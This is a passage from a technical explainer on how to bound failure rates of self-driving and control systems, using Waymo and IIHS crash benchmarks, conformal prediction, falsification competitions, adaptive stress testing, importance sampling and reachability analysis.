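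Chance is therefore no longer the main uncertainty for injury crashes. The choice of benchmark matters more, because companies must report every crash with an alleged injury to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't call the police. Waymo matches the two in several steps:

- It takes police-reported crashes and mileage from the same counties, leaving out freeways and keeping only passenger vehicles.
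- It assumes that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, and raises the human rate accordingly. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.
- It weights each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there, since dense districts have more crashes.
- It counts crashed vehicles and not crashes. A typical police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by everyone's mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

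Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison for testing whether replacing today's drivers reduces injuries, but a benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat.

### The insurers' check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, approached the reporting problem differently. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. If no two of the three researchers agreed, they settled the case by discussion. They kept 159 crashes, including all those rated "maybe".

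Of these crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which covered about 50 million miles in that period. This gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same regions. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes, the rates are 0.28 and 1.49 per million miles, so the Waymo rate is 81% lower.

The two studies find nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, but their benchmarks differ greatly in one city. The table shows human injury crashes per million miles. The middle column removes the 32% correction for unreported crashes, which Teoh and colleagues don't use.

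| Area | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains nearly all of the difference. In San Francisco a large gap remains, probably because the IIHS region includes Oakland and other nearby areas, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars drive. The 90% reduction that Waymo reports for San Francisco depends heavily on this choice of benchmark. Waymo's rate of 0.67 there would still be about half the human rate under the lower IIHS benchmark.

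Teoh and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. Their judgement of which crashes were reportable to police is subjective, and companies had redacted parts of nearly all the accounts. About half of the crashed Waymo cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human benchmark also includes faster roads, with only 8% of human drivers' crashes happening where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 48% of Waymo's. To check their judgement, the researchers looked at how often the records mentioned police involvement, and found it in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable and 16% of those they did not.

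The studies are not fully independent either, because both use companies' crash reports and Waymo's published mileage. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo released adequate mileage figures. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and calls for better federal data. The Drive, a motoring site, calls the limitations of the data "the real takeaway". That seems too strong for injury crashes, where two different methods agree on a large reduction, but it is fair for rarer outcomes.

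### Which severities the miles can settle

The third column applies the formula for clean runs to each crash severity. It gives the miles a fleet would have to drive without a crash of that severity to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is below the human rate.

| Severity | Human crashes per million miles | Clean miles needed | Waymo's crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 0.67 |
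| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 0.29 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 0.01 |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million | Not given separately |

The first three human rates are Waymo's benchmarks. The last comes from Teoh and colleagues, who count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on roads other than freeways, so it differs from RAND's figure for deaths on all roads.

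Waymo's data show conclusively that its cars have fewer crashes involving injuries or airbag deployments than human drivers would in these cities. There is also strong evidence that they have fewer serious-injury crashes, since Waymo's figures imply about three, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo's count could rise slightly because it excludes a crash from this category until it has obtained the police report.

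The IIHS sample is too small to compare death rates. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 over that distance, and would have had none about a third of the time. At the same human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271 million miles, so a count of zero or one would already be significantly low. But Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a significant result on deaths, and it doesn't list fatal crashes separately. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of showing a rate below RAND's benchmark, because the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

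Small categories have the same problem. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, which gives a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger data set has nine injury crashes involving cyclists, against 65 expected.

### Bounding the score of the next run

An evaluator may want to know how close the next run will come to breaking a rule, as well as whether it will. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that answers this from the ranks of past scores. Suppose an evaluator has computed the robustness of *n* runs, that is, the margin by which each satisfies an STL rule. If the next run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. The chance that it falls below the *j*-th lowest past score is therefore at most *j*/(*n* + 1):

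$$P\big(\rho_{n+1} \ge \rho_{(j)}\big) \ge 1 - \frac{j}{n+1}.$$

This requires only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The distribution can have any shape.

Suppose the five lowest scores in 100 runs under the headway rule are −0.10, −0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08 s. With *j* = 5, the next run will score at least 0.08 s with a probability of at least 1 − 5/101, or about 95%. This probability is an average over all the batches the evaluator might have collected, so the probability for a particular batch can be higher or lower.

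Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use a Beta distribution to describe this variation. They prove that if *k* of *N* runs fail, the probability that a new run is safe follows Beta(*N* − *k*, *k* + 1), with a mean of (*N* − *k*)/(*N* + 1). In the example, two of the 100 scores are negative, so the distribution is Beta(98, 3) and its mean is 97.0%. Its 5th percentile is 93.8%, which corresponds to a failure rate of 6.2% and equals the binomial bound for two failures in 100 runs.

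The 97.0% figure is better treated as an estimate than a guarantee. Conformal prediction requires the evaluator to fix the permitted error rate in advance, but the proof sets it to (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 1) after counting the failures. The 93.8% figure is safe to use because the binomial argument supports it independently.

Tabbara and colleagues tested learned policies that take over from a simple controller when a simulated overtaking manoeuvre looks dangerous. The simple controller ignored the other two cars and failed in 46% of 50 runs. A combination of five learned policies reduced the failure rate to 4% (two failures), and the best single policy reduced it to 2% (one failure). The upper bounds on these rates are 12.1% and 9.1%, and 50 runs are too few to show which of the two is safer.

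### Runs that repeat each other

All these bounds assume the runs are independent. If an evaluator drives ten routes ten times each, and the route alone determines whether the car fails, then 100 clean runs contain only ten independent observations, and the bound is 26% rather than 3%. In the extreme case, a simulator that starts from the same seed every time produces the same run 100 times, which provides only one observation.

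Selective reporting causes a similar error. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a controller, each with a failure rate of 3%, and tests each on 100 runs. The chance that at least one version has no failures is 39%. If the developer reports only that version's runs, the 3/*n* bound no longer has 95% confidence. Testing the chosen version on a fresh batch of runs would restore it.

### A controller that changes

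A developer who finds a failure usually fixes it, and the runs from before the fix then come from a different controller. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would make each result less certain. More than four-fifths of its miles date from after 2024, so the average mostly reflects recent software, but it can't show whether the latest release made driving less safe. By the figures above, a new release would need at least 14 million miles without a serious injury to show an improvement over human drivers on that measure alone.

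Even a change meant to make a controller more cautious can invalidate a bound. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give a small example. The state *x* must stay at or above zero. The engineer's model predicts that a positive input *u* raises *x*, but in the real system a positive input lowers it:

$$\text{model: } \dot{x} = u, \qquad \text{reality: } \dot{x} = -(1+x)\,u.$$

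The controller used for testing always applies a negative input. In reality this raises *x*, so every test run is safe. The engineer measures the model's error in those runs, uses conformal prediction to bound it, and builds a new controller that adds this bound as a safety margin. Near zero the new controller applies a large positive input, which the model wrongly predicts is safe, and this drives *x* below zero. The bound was correct for the old controller's runs, but the new controller visits states and uses inputs that those runs never covered.

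As a remedy, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the controller in small steps. Before each step, they calculate how much the change could increase the model error and enlarge the margin by that amount. Then they collect new runs with the updated controller and repeat. The guarantee now depends on a limit on how much the trajectories can change when the controller changes, and an evaluator can't obtain that limit from clean runs of a black box.

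### Test conditions that differ from the road

One reader concluded from RAND's graph that a million test miles would be enough to judge the crash rate. In a reply on a system-safety mailing list, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Thomas (2016) added that the cars must drive those miles "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human fleet. Waymo's results, for instance, include almost no driving in snow.

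Changing the test conditions can greatly increase the failure rate. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a throttle controller to hold a simulated F-16 at a target speed. It met the requirement in all 20 runs under normal conditions, which gives an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate. They then changed the aerodynamic model, capped the throttle, added sensor noise and delays, and moved the target speed in mid-flight. The controller failed in eight of 20 runs. Part of this increase comes from a stricter requirement, which was to stay within 2% of the target speed over the last 5 s instead of within 5% over the last 10 s.

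Several methods correct a bound for changed conditions, and each replaces the assumption of equal conditions with another one. *Weighting* gives more influence to the test runs that resemble the new conditions. Each run *x* gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{road}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}.$$

In the first section's car-following example, long braking was five times as common on a second road. Giving runs with long braking a weight of 5 raises the estimated failure rate for that road from 1% to 5%.

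Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, apply this idea to learned STL formulas that classify trajectories. They assume that the same trajectory would get the same label in both settings, and that every kind of trajectory that occurs in deployment could also have occurred in the original data. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of trajectory, such as long braking, that is missing from the test runs. The true weights are unknown, so they estimate them from a limited sample of deployment runs by comparing how densely the two sets of runs lie around each trajectory. They also cap the weights to keep them stable. The theoretical guarantee holds for the true weights, so it is only approximate with estimated ones.

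*Enlarging the bound* avoids estimating weights, but the evaluator must know how far apart the two sets of conditions can be. One such distance is the total variation ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The failure rate can't rise by more than ε:

$$p_{\text{road}} \le p_{\text{test}} + \varepsilon.$$

For the two roads in the example, ε is 0.04, and the failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, the most this inequality allows. Beirami and Islam describe a more general version, which requires the new conditions to lie within a known distance of the old ones. To certify a failure rate below one in a million, an evaluator would have to know that ε is also below one in a million, and it's hard to see what data could establish that.

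A third approach, adaptive conformal prediction, adjusts the threshold after each observed error, so it can handle arbitrary changes. But Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that it generally gives no probabilistic guarantee for control. It is also poorly suited to systems where each error is a crash, because it learns from errors.

### Failures outside the definition

A bound covers only the events that the evaluator counts. When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car allegedly contributed. This keeps the comparison consistent, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. So if a driverless car brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide while avoiding it, neither the human benchmark nor Waymo's result includes the car that braked. The racing driver's bound of 4.7% likewise covers only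 late returns to the track, not collisions.

Teoh and colleagues add that having a lower crash rate than human drivers is not enough to make a driverless service "safe". The comparison sets the acceptable rate at the current human rate, which includes crashes caused by drivers' worst habits.

### A low average and a certain failure

The failure rate is an average over situations. If situation *j* makes up a share *q*<sub>j</sub> of all runs and the controller fails in it with probability *p*<sub>j</sub>, then

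$$p = \sum_j q_j\, p_j.$$

The following car's failure rate is 1%, but it breaks the 10 m rule every time the lead car brakes for three seconds or more. How often a passenger experiences these violations therefore depends on how often the lead car brakes that long, which may be never on some roads and at every stop behind a bus that brakes this way.

The problem is easier to miss when the situation is rarer. Suppose a controller always fails at a particular kind of roadworks that appears in one run out of 10,000, and never fails anywhere else. A test of 1,000 random runs has a 90% chance of not including those roadworks. The controller's failure rate of 0.01% might look excellent next to a human benchmark, but a fleet that makes 20,000 runs a day would fail at those roadworks about twice a day. The conformal guarantee doesn't help, because it too is an average over all situations.

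Real crash statistics have the same limitation. Teoh and colleagues mention that federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Neither this single crash nor a low citywide crash rate shows how well the cars handle school zones.

An evaluator can bound the failure rate for one situation by applying the same formulas to runs that contain it. To show that the controller fails in fewer than 1% of encounters with the roadworks, the evaluator needs about 300 encounters without a failure. Random driving would need about three million runs to produce that many encounters. In a simulator, the evaluator could stage all 300, but only after discovering that these roadworks are worth testing.

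## Searching for rare failures and weighting what is found

To discover conditions like those roadworks, an evaluator with a simulator can let an algorithm choose the conditions of each run instead of drawing them at random. In falsification, the algorithm picks a sequence of disturbances **x**, simulates the run, scores it, and uses the score to pick the next sequence. The score *c* is usually the robustness or the miss distance, which is how close the vehicles came to each other. The search is then an optimisation problem:

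$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{x}} \; c\big(f(\mathbf{x})\big).$$

With robustness as the score, the algorithm stops as soon as it finds a run below zero.

In the car-following example from the first section, the gap must never fall below 10 m. The score is the smallest gap minus 10, so a negative score is a violation. Suppose the lead car can brake or hold its speed in each second, and the search begins with no braking, which scores 10. The algorithm changes one second at a time and keeps any change that lowers the score. Each added second of braking reduces the smallest gap by 4 m, so the score falls from 10 to 6, 2 and then −2, and the search finds a violation in about four simulations. Random sampling from the original probabilities would need about 100.

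A search that accepts only changes that lower the score can get stuck where every small change raises it. Corso and colleagues describe several algorithms that can escape, including simulated annealing, which accepts a worse sequence **x**′ in place of the current sequence **x** with probability exp(−β(*c*(**x**′) − *c*(**x**))). If β is 0.5, it accepts a change that raises the score by 4 about 14% of the time.

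Near misses are often good places to start searching for failures. Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, extracted short stretches around near misses from crash-free simulations. They reran each stretch after replacing a nearby vehicle with a different model or changing its steering angle. This exposed 128.7% more failures than picking the stretches at random.

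### How a poor score misleads the search

If the score were just pass or fail, the first three runs of the following car would all score the same, and the algorithm would have no basis for keeping the added braking. Robustness has similar flat regions when a rule depends on a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether a gear is engaged.

Quantities on different scales cause another problem. One benchmark rule for a simulated automatic transmission says that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 s. To break it, a run needs low revs and high speed together. By the rules for robustness, the score is

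$$\max\{\text{highest rpm} - 3000,\;\; 35 - \text{highest speed}\}.$$

A run that reaches 3,600 rpm and a speed of 30 scores max{600, 5} = 600, while one that reaches 3,500 rpm and a speed of 10 scores max{500, 25} = 500. The search ranks the second run higher because its score is lower, although its speed is much further from a violation. Speed has almost no influence on the score until the rpm is close to 3,000.

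### The 2025 falsification competition

This rule comes from an annual competition for falsification tools. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools that search for violations of a shared set of requirements. Each tool made ten attempts per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. For random sampling and four of the tools, the table shows how many of the ten attempts succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in the successful ones.

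| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | ForeSee | FReaK | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 5 (406) | 10 (5) | 0 |
| Transmission: low revs imply low speed | 10 (74) | 10 (201) | 10 (57) | 10 (7) | 10 (187) |
| Five cars in a line: the last gap keeps recovering | 0 | 1 (561) | 7 (477) | 10 (177) | 0 |
| Steam condenser: pressure stays within a narrow band | Not run | 0 | 0 | 10 (45) | 0 |
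| Engine: fuel mixture stays near its target at high power | 0 | 0 | 10 (1) | No result | 0 |

On the revs-and-speed rule, two guided tools needed more than twice as many simulations as random sampling. The mismatch in scales may be one reason, though Ψ-TaLiRo also had to split its 1,500 simulations among all the transmission rules. ForeSee avoids the mismatch by working on one part of the formula at a time, and it needed fewer simulations than random sampling.

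FReaK did best on the first four rows. It fits a simpler model to the simulations so far, computes the worst trajectory the model allows, and tries the corresponding input on the real system. If the run isn't a violation, FReaK refits the model with the new data.

ForeSee found a violation of the engine requirement on its first simulation every time, before it had any score to learn from, so its success there must come from how it picks its first input. For a requirement about how long fourth gear must stay engaged, ATheNA used a hand-written score based on the shape of the throttle and brake signals instead of robustness. It failed in all ten attempts, while random sampling, which uses no score, succeeded in three.

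Khandait and colleagues did not declare a winner. The teams ran the tools on their own machines, and some tools needed tuning for each experiment. The ATheNA team wrote its scores after reverse-engineering the models, which an outsider with only black-box access could not do.

The next year's *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) includes results for a tool that uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs. In all ten attempts, the tool's first simulation broke the speed rule in the first row. The prompts kept the original signal names, so the model could probably infer that full throttle makes a car go fast. On a rule that combines three requirements on revs and speed, the tool and random sampling both succeeded in all ten attempts, but the tool averaged 351 simulations and random sampling averaged 149.

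### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification can return a violation so improbable that nobody would fix it. Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures instead. It trains a second policy by reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances, step by step, with a reward such as

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run ends in a collision,}\\ -\lambda - k\,d_{\min} & \text{if it ends without one,}\\ \log p(a_t) & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

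where *a*<sub>t</sub> is the disturbance at step *t*, *d*<sub>min</sub> is the miss distance, and λ and *k* are penalties that the evaluator sets. The penalties push the policy towards collisions, and the log-probabilities push it towards ordinary disturbances. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, the logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence.

Suppose a car crashes whenever its sensor errors add up to three standard deviations, and the errors follow a normal distribution. Leaving out constants, the penalty for an error of *k* standard deviations is *k*²/2. A single error of three standard deviations has a penalty of 4.5, while three errors of one standard deviation have a total penalty of 1.5. The policy should therefore learn to choose three small errors, which are about 20 times (e³) as probable as the single large one.

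### A commercial trucking planner

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the search adds errors to the car's position as the truck perceives it. The noise model makes larger errors more likely when the car is farther away. At 50 m ahead, for example, the standard deviation along the road is 2 m. The researchers treat this model as the worst noise that a sensor specification would allow, and they did not measure a real sensor.

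They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce whole sequences of errors. The method simulates a batch of sequences, keeps the 30% with the smallest miss distance, retrains the model on those, and repeats.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Average log-probability of collisions | Computing cost per collision |
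|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | None | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Plain sampling found no failures in 26 hours, although a simple textbook driver model failed in 40% of runs under the same method. Adaptive stress testing found collisions with little computation, but they were extremely improbable under the noise model and tended to follow a single pattern, a problem called mode collapse. The diffusion model found only nine collisions, but these were more varied and about as probable as ordinary noise sequences.

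Warner and colleagues class four of the nine collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 m/s², and attribute the other five to the planner. This division is questionable because the required deceleration grows as the gap shrinks and becomes very large just before almost any impact. On average, it exceeded 7 m/s² only 0.23 s before the collision, and an earlier response might still have prevented the crash.

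To make the failures useful to engineers, the researchers grouped the error sequences from 300 runs of adaptive stress testing. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that account for as much of the variation between the sequences as possible. They described each sequence by how strongly it contained each pattern, and a clustering algorithm found three groups. They converted each group back into a typical error sequence and replayed it. These sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested. The largest values in the patterns came just before the collision, which suggests that the planner is most sensitive to errors at that point.

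The three groups are not a complete list of the planner's weaknesses, because they come from the method that suffered from mode collapse and the search could only alter the perceived position of one vehicle. It could not have found, for example, a failure caused by a car that the sensors miss entirely.

### Importance sampling

The 94.6% and 3.1% in the table are not failure rates, because the search chose the errors to cause collisions. Importance sampling can turn runs from a biased source into an estimate of the real rate. The evaluator draws disturbances from a distribution *q* that makes failures common, and weights each failure by *p*/*q*, as in the earlier correction for changed road conditions:

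$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{run } i \text{ fails}} w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)}.$$

Here *N* counts all the runs, but the sum includes only those that fail.

Researchers search for rare failures and weight what they find because plain sampling needs too many runs. To estimate a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ to within about 10%, plain sampling needs about 10ʳ⁺² runs, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). For a failure rate of one in a million, that is 100 million runs.

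In the car-following example, the lead car brakes for three seconds or more in 1% of runs, and all of these runs break the 10 m rule. Suppose *q* gives three, four and five seconds of braking a probability of 20% each, and the evaluator simulates 100 runs:

| Seconds of braking | *p* | *q* | Weight *p*/*q* | Runs | Runs × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 22 | 0.770 |
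| 4 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 17 | 0.170 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 21 | 0.105 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.990 | 0.4 | – | 40 | 0 |

The last column sums to 1.045, and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 1.05%, close to the true 1%. The standard error with this *q* is 0.13 percentage points. Plain sampling would need about 5,800 runs for the same precision.

The best possible *q* draws only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Here it would give the three kinds of failure 70%, 20% and 10%. Every weight would then be 0.01, and a single run would give the exact failure rate. Constructing this *q* requires already knowing the failure rate, so algorithms approach it in rounds. They sample from the current *q*, give more weight to the runs closest to failure, fit a new *q* to the weighted runs, and repeat.

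### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a chain of less rare events. The evaluator picks a series of falling score thresholds, the last of which is failure itself, and multiplies the conditional probabilities:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(c < c_1)\times P(c < c_2 \mid c < c_1)\times \dots \times P(c < 0 \mid c < c_{m-1}).$$

For a failure rate of one in 10,000, this can work as follows:

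1. Simulate 1,000 ordinary runs, and set *c*₁ so that the lowest 10% of the scores fall below it.
2. Make small random changes to the disturbances in those 100 runs, accepting or rejecting each change so that the disturbances keep their original relative probabilities. Reject any run that scores above *c*₁. Continue until there are 1,000 runs below *c*₁.
3. Set *c*₂ at the lowest 10% of these scores, and repeat until about 10% of the runs are failures.

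After four levels, the estimate is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, from fewer than 4,000 runs. If the runs at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 19%. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs to match that. The real error is larger because the changed runs resemble the ones they started from.

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, presented 17 research papers on testing automated driving to 21 practitioners at one car company. One paper combined subset simulation with the random-change step described above (Markov chain Monte Carlo). The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but that high-dimensional scenario spaces were a key limitation. They said that even simple scenarios have many parameters, and that papers often leave unclear which ones they vary. They also said that many of the company's scenarios are recordings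 that its tools cannot freely modify, which rules out some searches.

Importance sampling works especially poorly in many dimensions because a run's weight is the product of *p*/*q* over its steps. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for long language model outputs, but it applies equally to long drives. If *p*/*q* is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the run's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate.

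### The failure that the sampler never draws

Suppose a controller fails in two unrelated ways, A and B, each with probability one in 10,000, so the true failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴. The search finds A and builds a *q* that produces it in half of all runs. Under this *q*, B has a probability of one in a million.

In 1,000 runs, the evaluator sees about 500 failures of type A, each with a weight of 10⁻⁴/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁴. The chance of seeing B even once is 0.1%. The estimate is therefore almost certainly close to

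$$\frac{500 \times 2\times10^{-4}}{1000} = 1\times10^{-4},$$

with a standard error of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The 95% interval runs from 0.94 to 1.06 in 10,000, and the true value is twice the estimate. With 100,000 runs the error bar would be ten times smaller, but there would still be a 90% chance of missing B.

The estimator is unbiased in theory because B, on the rare occasions it appears, has a weight of 10⁻⁴/10⁻⁶ = 100. One such failure in a batch of 1,000 runs would raise the estimate to about 10%, or 500 times the true failure rate. Almost every batch gives a wrong estimate, even though the average over all possible batches is correct.

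The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size (∑*w*)²/∑*w*², is low when a few large weights dominate. It doesn't help here because all the weights the evaluator sees are equal, so the effective sample size is 500, the best possible value for 500 failures. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn of this kind of dangerous underestimate that no diagnostic detects.

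*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) also shows this problem in experiments with adaptive methods, which include a two-dimensional example with three separate failure regions. Two existing methods gave biased estimates, and the bias tended to grow as failures became rarer or samples fewer. The paper's own method was essentially unbiased in most cases. It used three sampling distributions for the three failure regions in the two-dimensional example, but someone evaluating a black-box system would not know how many regions to expect.

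Subset simulation can also miss B, because its early levels keep only the runs with the lowest scores. A controller that fails to detect stationary lorries may have excellent scores in every run that doesn't include a stationary lorry. The levels will then concentrate on some other failure whose near misses also have low scores.

### Remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to keep some ordinary runs in the mix. In a defensive mixture, a share α of the runs comes from a distribution *s* aimed at known failures, and the rest comes from *p*:

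$$q = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p}{q} \le W_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.5, no weight can exceed 2, so a surprise failure can no longer raise the estimate 500-fold. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* uses this limit to prove a bound for a finite number of runs. With confidence 1 − δ,

$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \hat{P}_{\text{fail}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W_{\max}\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)},$$

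where *V̂* is the sample variance of the weighted results. The bound holds even if *s* misses a failure mode completely. It assumes that the runs are independent and that the evaluator can compute both densities.

This protection requires many runs. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is at least 8.6/*N*, whereas *N* runs without a failure under ordinary conditions give a bound of 3/*N*. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million would therefore take more than 8.6 million runs, however good *s* is. The method does better when failures are more common. In a simulated quadrotor test with a million runs and a true failure rate of about 1.37%, it gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. The gain was small partly because *s* was based on a learned failure region that missed some of the failures.

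Only the ordinary runs guard against missing a failure that nobody suspects, and they find it no faster than plain sampling does. To find such failures faster, an evaluator has to assume something about where they are.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) takes this approach by dividing the failure set into regions, finding the most likely point of each, and building *q* as a mixture that covers all these points. In the example, *q* would have one component for A and one for B. For a black box, a neural network first has to learn the failure set from simulated runs, so the approach works only if the learned set includes B. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) instead adds a component that draws extreme disturbances more often, and reduces its share as the rounds proceed. This should help if B results from an extreme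 disturbance, but less if B results from an unusual combination of ordinary ones.

Another approach is to measure how well the tests cover the space of disturbances. One such measure, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball in this space that contains no test. Corso and colleagues note that it is hard to compute in many dimensions and can be overly conservative. Using it also means assuming that similar disturbances lead to similar behaviour, because tests can miss a failure region smaller than the gaps between them. Closing these gaps quickly becomes impossible as the number of disturbances grows. With 20 disturbances and 11 test values for each, a full grid has about 7 × 10²⁰ points.

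A third kind of measure estimates how much of the disturbance space leads to failure. In the 2025 competition, only Part-X, a part of Ψ-TaLiRo, provided one. It divides the space into regions, fits a statistical model of the score in each, and calculates 95% bounds on the share of the space that violates the requirement. For a rule about how long second gear must stay engaged, it reported an upper bound of zero, even though it had found a violation in all ten attempts. Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation of the same rule, which suggests that violations fill more than 1% of the space. Part-X assumes that the score varies smoothly within small regions, which may not be true when gears change. Khandait and colleagues report the bounds without analysing them in depth.

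### When a search finds nothing

In the 2026 competition, none of the tools that tried the steam condenser requirement found a violation. FReaK, which did not enter that year, had found one in all ten attempts on the same benchmark a year earlier, using about 45 simulations each time. Someone who read only the 2026 results could easily conclude that the condenser's neural-network controller was safe.

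A failed search shows only that one algorithm, with one score, one set of allowed disturbances and one budget, did not find a violation. Even minor settings can change the result. When Warner and colleagues tuned adaptive stress testing for the truck, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the share of runs with a collision from 96% to 3%.

A search that finds no failures also gives no bound on the failure rate. If 1,500 runs drawn at random from *p* contain no violation, the failure rate under *p* is below 0.2% with 95% confidence. The same calculation doesn't work for 1,500 guided runs, because the algorithm chose them based on earlier results instead of drawing them independently from *p*.

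Before searching a controller for failures, an evaluator can test the search on a controller with a known fault, such as one that ignores motorcycles. If the search misses the known fault, its failure to find anything in the real controller is very weak evidence of safety. If it finds the known fault quickly but finds nothing in the real controller, the real controller probably doesn't have a fault of that kind, though it may have others that are harder to find.

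## Proving that no trajectory within a model is unsafe

To rule out violations altogether, an evaluator can calculate with whole sets of states instead of single runs. A successful calculation proves that no trajectory is unsafe, but only within a mathematical model of the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings.

### Forward and backward reachable sets

A forward calculation starts from the set *R*₀ of all allowed starting states and works out every state that could come next:

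$$R_{t+1} = \{\, f(\mathbf{s}, u(\mathbf{s}), \mathbf{w}) \;:\; \mathbf{s} \in R_t,\ \mathbf{w} \in W \,\}.$$

Here *u*(**s**) is the controller's action in state **s**, **w** is any disturbance from an allowed set *W*, and *f* now gives the state one step later. If none of the sets up to step *T* contains an unsafe state, no trajectory in the model is unsafe within *T* steps.

A backward calculation starts from the unsafe states and finds the states that could lead to them. If none of the states it finds is an allowed starting state, the system is safe.

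In the car-following example, both cars start at 20 m/s and 20 m apart. Suppose the lead car may brake at 4 m/s² in either, both or neither of the first two seconds. After three seconds the gap is 12, 16 or 20 m, and the forward sets contain no gap below the 10 m minimum. Working backwards, each second of braking by the lead car reduces the gap by 4 m, so with two seconds of braking, only starting gaps below 18 m lead to a violation. The 20 m start is outside that set. If the lead car could brake for three seconds, the limit would be 22 m and the start would be inside the set.

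### False alarms from over-approximation

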